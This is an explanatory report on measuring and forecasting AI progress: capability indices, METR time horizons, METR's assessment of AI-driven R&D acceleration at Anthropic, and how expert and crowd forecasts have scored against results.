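| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

Scores on the ECI rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, and by almost 25 in the 21 months from o1 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship. Old scores can shift slightly between editions of the index. A later edition gives o1 142.7 instead of 142.3, a tiny change compared with the gaps between generations.

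METR's series is much rougher. Its estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the true difference could be close to zero or several times larger. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14 and a half hours, and Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have made it 8 hours or 20. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

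These intervals widen when a model starts solving the longest tasks in the suite, because it fails too few of them to show where its success rate drops to half. METR's method therefore has a practical limit, even though it has no maximum score like an ordinary benchmark. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and Mythos Preview was already at that limit.

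Longer tasks would fix this, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He also doubts that many experienced programmers would take part, since some would have to leave their jobs.

### Why the index is smoother than its parts

An index like the ECI could look smooth even if every ability it measures arrived in a jump, as Gwern suspects of the loss curve. If an index averages 25 benchmarks, and each score typically differs from its own trend by 15 points, independent deviations will partly cancel and the average will typically be off by only 15/√25, or 3 points. A sudden gain of 50 points on one benchmark raises the average by 2. The ECI is a fitted score, not a plain average, but a single odd result has a similarly small effect because the score is fitted to all the other results too.

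A jump shared by all the benchmarks still shows up in their average. If a new training method raises all 25 scores by 10 points, the average rises by 10. A bend in a broad index is therefore more informative than a jump on a single test, because it means something improved many abilities at about the same time.

Some of the smoothness comes from plotting only the best model so far. That line can't fall, and when one company makes little progress in a year, another company's release often keeps it rising. Frequent releases can also look like faster progress. To guard against this, Epoch AI repeated its analysis with four arrangements of the data, including one that filled in values between record-setting models, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

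### The steeper slope since 2024

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The later rate was about 15 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 8.

Reasoning models are the obvious candidate for the cause, and they could still explain the bend even though OpenAI didn't release a preview of o1 until September 2024, five months later. If scores jump and then climb more steeply, a line with a single bend has to start turning before the jump to fit them. If scores rose 8 points a year before September and 15 points a year after, a jump of just 3 points that month would move the best-fitting bend back to about April.

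In April 2026 Epoch AI examined the link to reasoning models more directly by testing eight possible curves on the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon and the mathematics index. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. Across all three measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. Several curves that bend steadily upwards did almost as well, so the data can't establish how fast progress will be from here.

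The researchers also tested a fourth measure, based on an unusual programming benchmark called WeirdML, and found no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers may not have targeted such conditions in their reinforcement learning. The analysis may also have missed a real change, since it included only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

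The exception matters because the other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that can't be checked this way. The acceleration may therefore partly reflect developers' progress on tasks that suit reinforcement learning.

Growth in METR's time horizons has also sped up. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the horizon multiplies by about 3.6, 7 and 17 each year, respectively. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months, so 89 days may be too short.

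The ECI and METR time-horizon series agree fairly well. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 8 points a year means a doubling every 7.5 months, and 14 points a year means one every 4.3 months. Both are close to the doubling times measured on METR's tasks in the two periods. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested, and both series depend heavily on programming.

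Judged by released models from all companies together, progress sped up once and has since continued at a steady pace. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the public index had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, about the same rate as in its earlier estimate.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Released models may no longer be enough to judge progress by. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether its progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR relied on these records and interviews and never tried the unreleased models itself.

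METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old pace, and members of its team disagreed with one another.

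The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because it accounts for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The result also depends on the date of the bend. When Anthropic made a similar calculation for Mythos Preview in April 2026, a bend at Opus 4.5 gave a slope 1.86 times the old one. A bend at Opus 4.6, about three months later, gave 4.28 times, because there was hardly any data after that point.

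A ratio also depends on how slow the earlier period was. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration on the public record came from catching up with its rivals. If Anthropic's old pace had been 20% higher than its scores suggest, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR's possible explanations for the gap were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

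### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. If the guess is right and the pace has doubled, Anthropic's progress without AI assistance would now be about 1.2 times its old rate. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had taken a similar view of that earlier period, arguing that AI assistance probably wasn't enough to explain Mythos Preview.

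Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Todd points to an earlier METR study in which programmers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them.

Even if the twelvefold gain is accurate, the overall pace might only double. Suppose 55% of the time needed to produce a better model is spent on work that AI speeds up twelvefold, and 45% on things it can't speed up, such as waiting for training runs. The total time falls to 45% plus a twelfth of 55%, or about half. Making the assistant twice as good would then save very little more time, unless it also reduced the waiting.

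METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both claims can be true, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. It is difficult to separate the effect of AI from that of new colleagues who also use it, and METR's 80% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement.

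Outsiders can't check that judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis.

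METR said it may have overstated the acceleration if progress is slower on what it calls messy tasks, which are hard to define or grade, or if Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow. It may have understated the acceleration if further automation is already speeding up research, and it noted that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in that finding.

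### What unreleased models change

The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, a released model, put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October 2026.

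The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small, but the internal models also affect which explanation fits. The released models alone, as a post on the blog thezvi explains, are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate of progress. In that case, later models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. The internal models were too far above that path, which makes a lasting increase in the rate of progress more likely. But they are only a few models from one company, and they come at the end of the trend line, where each one has the most influence on the slope.

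Unreleased models also complicate the dates on public charts. METR dated one model that Anthropic never released by the day most employees got access to it. A chart of public releases can't include such a model, even if staff are already using it to build the next one. If companies start to hold models back for longer, the trend on public charts will flatten even if development hasn't slowed.

This delay has consequences for safety rules. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, which it treats as a warning threshold. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section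 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the company might already have crossed the threshold by then.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argued in November 2026 that charts like these greatly exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. He uses figures OpenAI and Google published on how often their models succeed at tasks inside the companies. In September 2026, OpenAI released monthly results for January to July, and in November it released a longer series with a revised method. Google published a similar chart for a single period when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model.

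According to Naam, the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's tasks are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

Naam arrived at 16 minutes by raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the model's tools. He says this uncertainty doesn't alter his overall conclusions. The adjustment can lengthen the horizon considerably because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If a tenth of all requests were impossible, a model that succeeded at 80% of all requests would succeed at 89% of the possible ones. On a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon on possible tasks would then be about three times as long. An error of that size would shrink a 33-fold gap to 11-fold, which is still large.

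The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain. The longest 80% horizon METR has measured is about 4 hours, for Mythos Preview, and the longer figures for newer models come from converting index scores into hours. But even 4 hours is 15 times as long as 16 minutes.

Part of the difference comes from whose time is being measured. METR's times are for a skilled programmer who doesn't specialise in the problem. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures reflect the time their own experts would take, and the full factor of ten applies, the gaps shrink to about 3-fold and 4-fold, which is around two doublings, or eight months of progress at the recent pace. A smaller factor would shrink the gaps less.

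The rest may come from differences between METR's tasks and workplace tasks. METR chooses tasks that are self-contained and easy to check. In a workplace, Lee points out, it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Help Net Security reported in September that OpenAI's agents had still needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which they succeeded.

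Naam's claim about growth is more serious for forecasters than the size of the gap. If both kinds of horizon doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would delay real work by only about 20 months relative to the benchmarks. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October, so the delay is getting longer. But four months is short, and staff may be giving better models vaguer and harder work, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved. Repeating a fixed set of real tasks with each new model would separate changes in the models from changes in the work.

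His figures conflict with METR's finding at Anthropic less directly than they seem to, because a company can speed up its research with models that reliably finish only short tasks, as long as its staff have many short tasks to give them. METR heard that the gains came mainly from AI assistance and that models were not yet making the most important contributions on their own. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas.

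### What a straight line can support

The public ECI has risen by about 14 points a year for two years, even as methods and the leading company changed. This is a good reason to expect the best released model of autumn 2027 to score around 180. A forecast of a much lower score needs a specific reason, such as slower growth in compute or longer delays before release.

The same reasoning would have failed in early 2024. Continuing the old slope of 8 points a year from GPT-4 gives about 154 for September 2026, but GPT-6 Astra scored 167. At five points per doubling of task length, that 13-point gap corresponds to tasks about six times as long. The trend was linear until reasoning models arrived, and no one could have predicted their arrival from it.

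Extrapolating time horizons is riskier because small differences in slope compound. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the 50% horizon would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in late 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, in autumn 2028 if it doubles every 131 days, and in early 2030 if it doubles every 196 days. All three doubling times come from the same chart. METR's suite has no tasks close to 2,000 hours long, so nobody could use it to confirm such a result. Success on a year of well-defined programming would also not establish success on a year of ordinary research.

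Hallucination, like any single failure, can persist while both series rise. It is also hard to detect from these numbers, because a benchmark that counts only right answers gives both an invented answer and an honest "I don't know" a score of zero.

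## Forecasts of AI progress scored against results

Unlike a trend line, a human forecaster can, at least in principle, take account of a new method that a company has announced but not yet released. Since 2016 researchers have collected thousands of forecasts of AI progress from experts, professional forecasters and the public, and many can now be checked because their dates have passed.

### How to score a forecast

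A forecast of a single number is of little use unless the forecaster also states how far off it might be. In most contests, forecasters therefore assign probabilities to all the possible results, and the scorer finds the percentile at which the actual result fell. If it fell at the 66th percentile, the forecaster had given a 66% chance to something lower. Over many questions, about one result in ten should fall below a forecaster's 10th percentile and about one in ten above the 90th. A forecaster has been too confident if results land at both extremes more often than that, and has expected too little progress if they keep landing near the top.

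For yes-or-no questions, a common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecaster who gave a 10% chance to an event that happened scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Someone who said 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecast scores 0.

One bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Forecasts about AI are harder to judge than most, because one new model can break the record on several benchmarks at once, so ten missed forecasts may come from a single mistake.

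### Steinhardt's contests

For a 2021 contest covering four benchmarks, Steinhardt recruited professional forecasters through a platform called Hypermind, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each question. His *AI forecasting one year in* reports the full results. The forecasters expected a score of about 13% on MATH, and the result was 50%. They expected the best MMLU score in June 2022 to be 57.1%, and it was 68%. Their forecast was also somewhat too low on a test of recognising actions in videos. It was too high only on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether an image classifier copes with small pictures altered to mislead it.

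Both language results fell far out in the upper tail of the forecasts, partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range without that limit. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on the range. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

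Steinhardt was surprised when the Hypermind crowd predicted 52% on MATH by 2025, and he wasn't sure that the top of his own range would have reached 50%. Barnett (2021) put a similar question to users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. The best score before 2025 was 94.8%.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June, and they were much better. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH result of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result of 86.4% at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU, with a median of 72.5% in mid-2022, although Steinhardt estimated that a model combining the strengths of two published models, Chinchilla and Google's Minerva, would score 74.2%.

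He also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed possible improvements on MATH and found a total gain of 14 points easy to imagine. By his account, the actual gain was 18 points. He attributes about 11 of them to GPT-4 being larger, better proportioned and trained on more text than the previous record-holder, and 8 to further training on step-by-step solutions, with 1 point lost because GPT-4 had less specialised mathematical training. The researchers had added the step-by-step training only to make solutions easier to parse, so although his total was close, nobody could have counted on those 8 points. He acknowledges that two results are too few to establish that anyone is well calibrated.

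### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. They made forecasts, argued with one another and revised their numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known. On four of the AI questions, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

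| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters did poorly, and the experts did better on all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the outcomes weren't independent, because better language models made all of them more likely. The 1 in 32,000 figure therefore overstates how badly the superforecasters did.

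Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. They didn't underestimate all technology, since both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that continues the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no better than continuing the trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely disasters, which suit such rules, so this doesn't mean that continuing the trend would have predicted the olympiad result.

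The tournament forecast that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only $100 million to $180 million. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the question, which asked about spending on compute for the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050. A reader of *Language models surprised us* looked up the earlier answers and found that the experts had begun much higher than the superforecasters. Discussion persuaded the experts to lower their forecasts, which made those forecasts less accurate, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little.

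### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run four surveys about the distant future with researchers who publish at leading conferences. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
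|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* gives the figures for the first three surveys, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) those for the last. (Portfolio has 2059 instead of 2060 for 2022.)

Nobody can score these dates yet, but their changes are informative. If researchers had no bias, new information should push their estimates later about as often as earlier. Between 2022 and 2024, the date for every task came forward by 13 years and then by another 5. Two moves in the same direction could be chance, and different people answered each time. Still, we would expect this pattern if researchers kept underestimating progress and correcting by too little.

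The two columns are 56 years apart in the latest survey, though they should be close together, since an occupation is made up of tasks and a machine that can do every task can do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such effects of wording among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Here the wording changes the forecast dates far more than all the progress since 2016 has, which makes it hard to take any single date seriously.

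The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Korzekwa and others at AI Impacts received answers from 2,778 researchers in 2023, up from 738 in 2022, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. About 10% of those invited to the December 2024 survey replied, leaving 1,580 in the analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds the researchers it invites.

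Some survey questions were about nearer, more concrete achievements. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list, around 2026, and it did so in 2021. They were too optimistic about games and robotics. In mid-2022 they thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay or answering simple factual questions better than an expert with a search engine. *Language models surprised us* concludes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

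### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A survey run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the end of 2025. They were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
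| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

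Forecasters erred in both directions on benchmarks. On the scale that straightens out an S-curve, the gain on Cybench was about twice the median forecast, and the gain on SWE-bench Verified was about half of it. Some respondents had expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores on hacking tests such as Cybench. Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 were about as accurate as the others, so a forecaster's long-range beliefs were little help in predicting the next year's scores.

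The Forecasting Research Institute's own panel did worse. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute began surveying the same experts repeatedly in June 2025, and they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined that August and later scored his own forecasts alongside the panel's. His were more optimistic than most but still far too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reports that he expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contests, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but the best model had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

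The panel's forecast of METR's time horizons soon looked too low. On 20 April 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd reports that by April AI had already reached 3 hours, the level most people expected for the end of the year. Superforecasters expected a model to reach 8 hours by 2028, sooner than the experts (2030) or the public (2037).

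Todd ranks the groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. He judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. He suggests that anyone who heard a company leader promise something in six months, and planned for it to take six to eighteen months, would have done well. The ranking is a rough guide, because Todd chose the forecasts and scored his own. But he reports his errors plainly, and in the two cases where the result fell outside his range, progress was faster than he had forecast.

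In a similar exercise, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) scores ten predictions its author made in January 2026. The author gave each of five easier tasks about an 80% chance and each of five harder ones a 20% chance, which implies that about five of the ten should happen by December. By 13 August, models had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the 2026 mathematics olympiad, clearly fulfilling two of the predictions. Two more had probably come true, depending on how strictly one reads them. A model could not yet organise a wedding for 100 guests. The author estimates that milestones arrived 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics furthest ahead.

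### Claimed and verified results in mathematics

Mathematics has produced the largest gap between forecast and outcome, if the recent claims are true. Todd reports that the median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem around 2054. The question gave as examples the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel were less pessimistic, giving a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

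In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In October it claimed hundreds of further results. Todd notes that nobody has formally validated the Navier–Stokes proof and that doing so could take several years. Until someone does, it would be wrong to count the 2054 forecast as 28 years off, because long proofs by good mathematicians have failed under scrutiny before.

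The evidence for smaller results is firmer. *Hurtling through 2026* refers to more than a dozen open questions for which AI agents had found a proof or a counterexample that a formal proof checker accepted. Such a checker is a program that tests every logical step, so the argument is almost certainly sound. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge how much the question matters.

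These results make one older forecast look too slow. A table of AI Impacts milestones in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists 2037 for proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. AI seems to have produced some mathematics of roughly that kind in 2026. Whether this meets the milestone depends on whether the AI also has to write the paper, which several people doubted it could do well enough.

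### Yudkowsky and Christiano on jumps and steady change

In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who had both worked for years on the dangers of advanced AI, argued publicly about whether it would arrive through jumps or steady change. Christiano expected progress to follow trends in measurable quantities, including benchmark scores and revenue, and offered to make predictions about any of them.

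Yudkowsky accepted that some curves were smooth, but he objected that nobody knew how to use them to predict the events that matter. He argued that nobody could use a smooth chart of human brain size over a million years to predict when people would land on the Moon. GPT-3 provided evidence for both sides. One participant's chart showed its error at predicting text only a year or two ahead of the trend, yet few people had foreseen what a model with that error could do.

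Christiano and Yudkowsky found it difficult to agree on a bet. Christiano could put numbers on his trends, but Yudkowsky expected surprises that he couldn't name beforehand, and he admitted that the right milestone is much easier to choose in hindsight. Another participant replied that someone who believes in jumps ought to be able to pick a measurable quantity and predict a break in its trend. That demand is fair, because a prediction of surprises that doesn't specify where they will occur is consistent with almost any result.

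Christiano and Yudkowsky both gave odds on one event, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records this as a hit for Yudkowsky.

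The win was modest, because the winner had given the event only twice the probability the other man had. A reader who began by trusting them equally should now favour the winner by two to one. His Brier score was 0.71 and the other man's was 0.85, both bad because each man thought a gold medal unlikely. The result also doesn't settle their argument, since either a sudden jump or steady progress faster than both men expected would have produced the medal. All the AI systems failed the hardest problem in 2025, and a year later several got full marks.

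### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters in the contests mostly underestimated progress, but some of the best-known predictions about AI overestimated it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". According to the AI Forecast Ledger, the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. The headcount refutes his advice about training but doesn't test his claim that software would read scans better, though people often treat the two as one prediction.

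The Ledger lists three more misses by heads of AI companies. Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

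Musk's claim failed by any ordinary reading. The other two are harder to score. Altman said only that what he described might happen and gave no probability, so nobody can say how wrong he was. By September 2025 Anthropic's programming agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year, so agents were being used for some work, though not in most offices. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, and predictions about one AI company's own code and about all the world's code could come true years apart.

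Only one of the Ledger's five settled forecasts came true, but this is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because the site deliberately collects bold predictions that attract attention. It would not have included a careful forecast of a 57% score on MMLU.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, is a better test because it contains many numerical predictions. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%. An event that the scenario places 12 months after its start would take about 18 months at the first rate and 16 months at the second.

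Individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Todd notes that by September 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion, far above the $38 billion that the scenario gives the leading company for that month. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon matched a central run of the forecasters' model, but it was a third slower than predicted by the graph they had shown readers, which contained an error.

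Lifland and Kokotajlo also now think that AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025 by less than the scenario assumed. By their revised estimate, this speedup, the scenario's most important quantity, was behind schedule from the start. They are grading their own work, but they have published the predictions and outcomes in full.

Ordinary forecasters have also sometimes predicted faster progress than occurred. Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs of this bias. The habit of underestimating AI is therefore only about five years old, and a forecaster who doubles every estimate to compensate could easily overshoot.

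### Where the errors came from

Todd says his forecasts were too low partly because the trend had changed. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a rate halfway between the old one and the new.

The panel's forecast of time horizons suggests that other people leaned even further towards the old rate. Going from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December takes 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which is roughly the long-run rate from before 2024. A doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6. The median expert was still in effect using the old rate two years after it had changed. Some experts may have doubted that METR could measure longer tasks, but that is unlikely to explain an estimate so close to the old rate.

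His other explanation is that he was thinking linearly near zero, and had not fully appreciated how much improvement a small rise at the bottom of an S-curve can represent. The forecasters of 2021 seem not to have made this mistake. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they began, and they predicted 12.7% for 2022 and 52% for 2025. On the logarithmic scale that straightens an S-curve, those figures are −2.6, −1.9 and +0.1, a fairly even rise of 0.7 or 0.8 a year, so their forecast had the right shape. But the actual score in 2022 was about 50%, or 0.0 on that scale, so the first year's improvement on that scale was almost four times what they expected.

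That whole gain came from the paper on Google's Minerva, which appeared just before the deadline. If the contest had ended two days earlier, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. In the first round of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% by 2024, apparently because many had missed that Minerva had just reached 50%.

Lucky timing can't explain the longer record, though. It should make forecasts too high as often as too low, and its effect should shrink over several years. By the start of 2025, the best MATH score was more than 40 points above the crowd's forecast for that June, and the timing of a single paper can't explain a gap that large.

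Forecasters also underestimated how much companies would spend. Steinhardt attributed about 11 of the 18 points gained on MATH in the year to June 2023 to a larger and better-trained model, so anyone who expected training runs to stop growing would have missed most of the improvement. Spending on the largest runs explains less of the progress since then. Scores kept rising in the year after GPT-4.5's release, although Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026, with great uncertainty, that no company had yet carried out a much larger training run than the one for that model.

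Effort may also affect accuracy. In 2022 Steinhardt thought, based on casual conversations, that AI researchers were worse forecasters than the Hypermind crowd. But when experts in the tournament gave written probabilities, with a small reward for accuracy, they beat the superforecasters on AI. Experts' informal remarks, including those quoted in newspapers, are probably a poor guide to what the same experts would say after an hour's thought.

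The predictions that were too fast, by contrast, mostly come from treating a test score as if it measured an effect on the economy. Hinton based his forecast of the number of radiologists on AI's ability to read scans, without allowing for the rest of the job, the growing demand for scans or the time hospitals take to change. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, on which the 2025 forecasts were almost perfect. Its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things going on at once, so a model can match human experts on the benchmark without being able to replace them.

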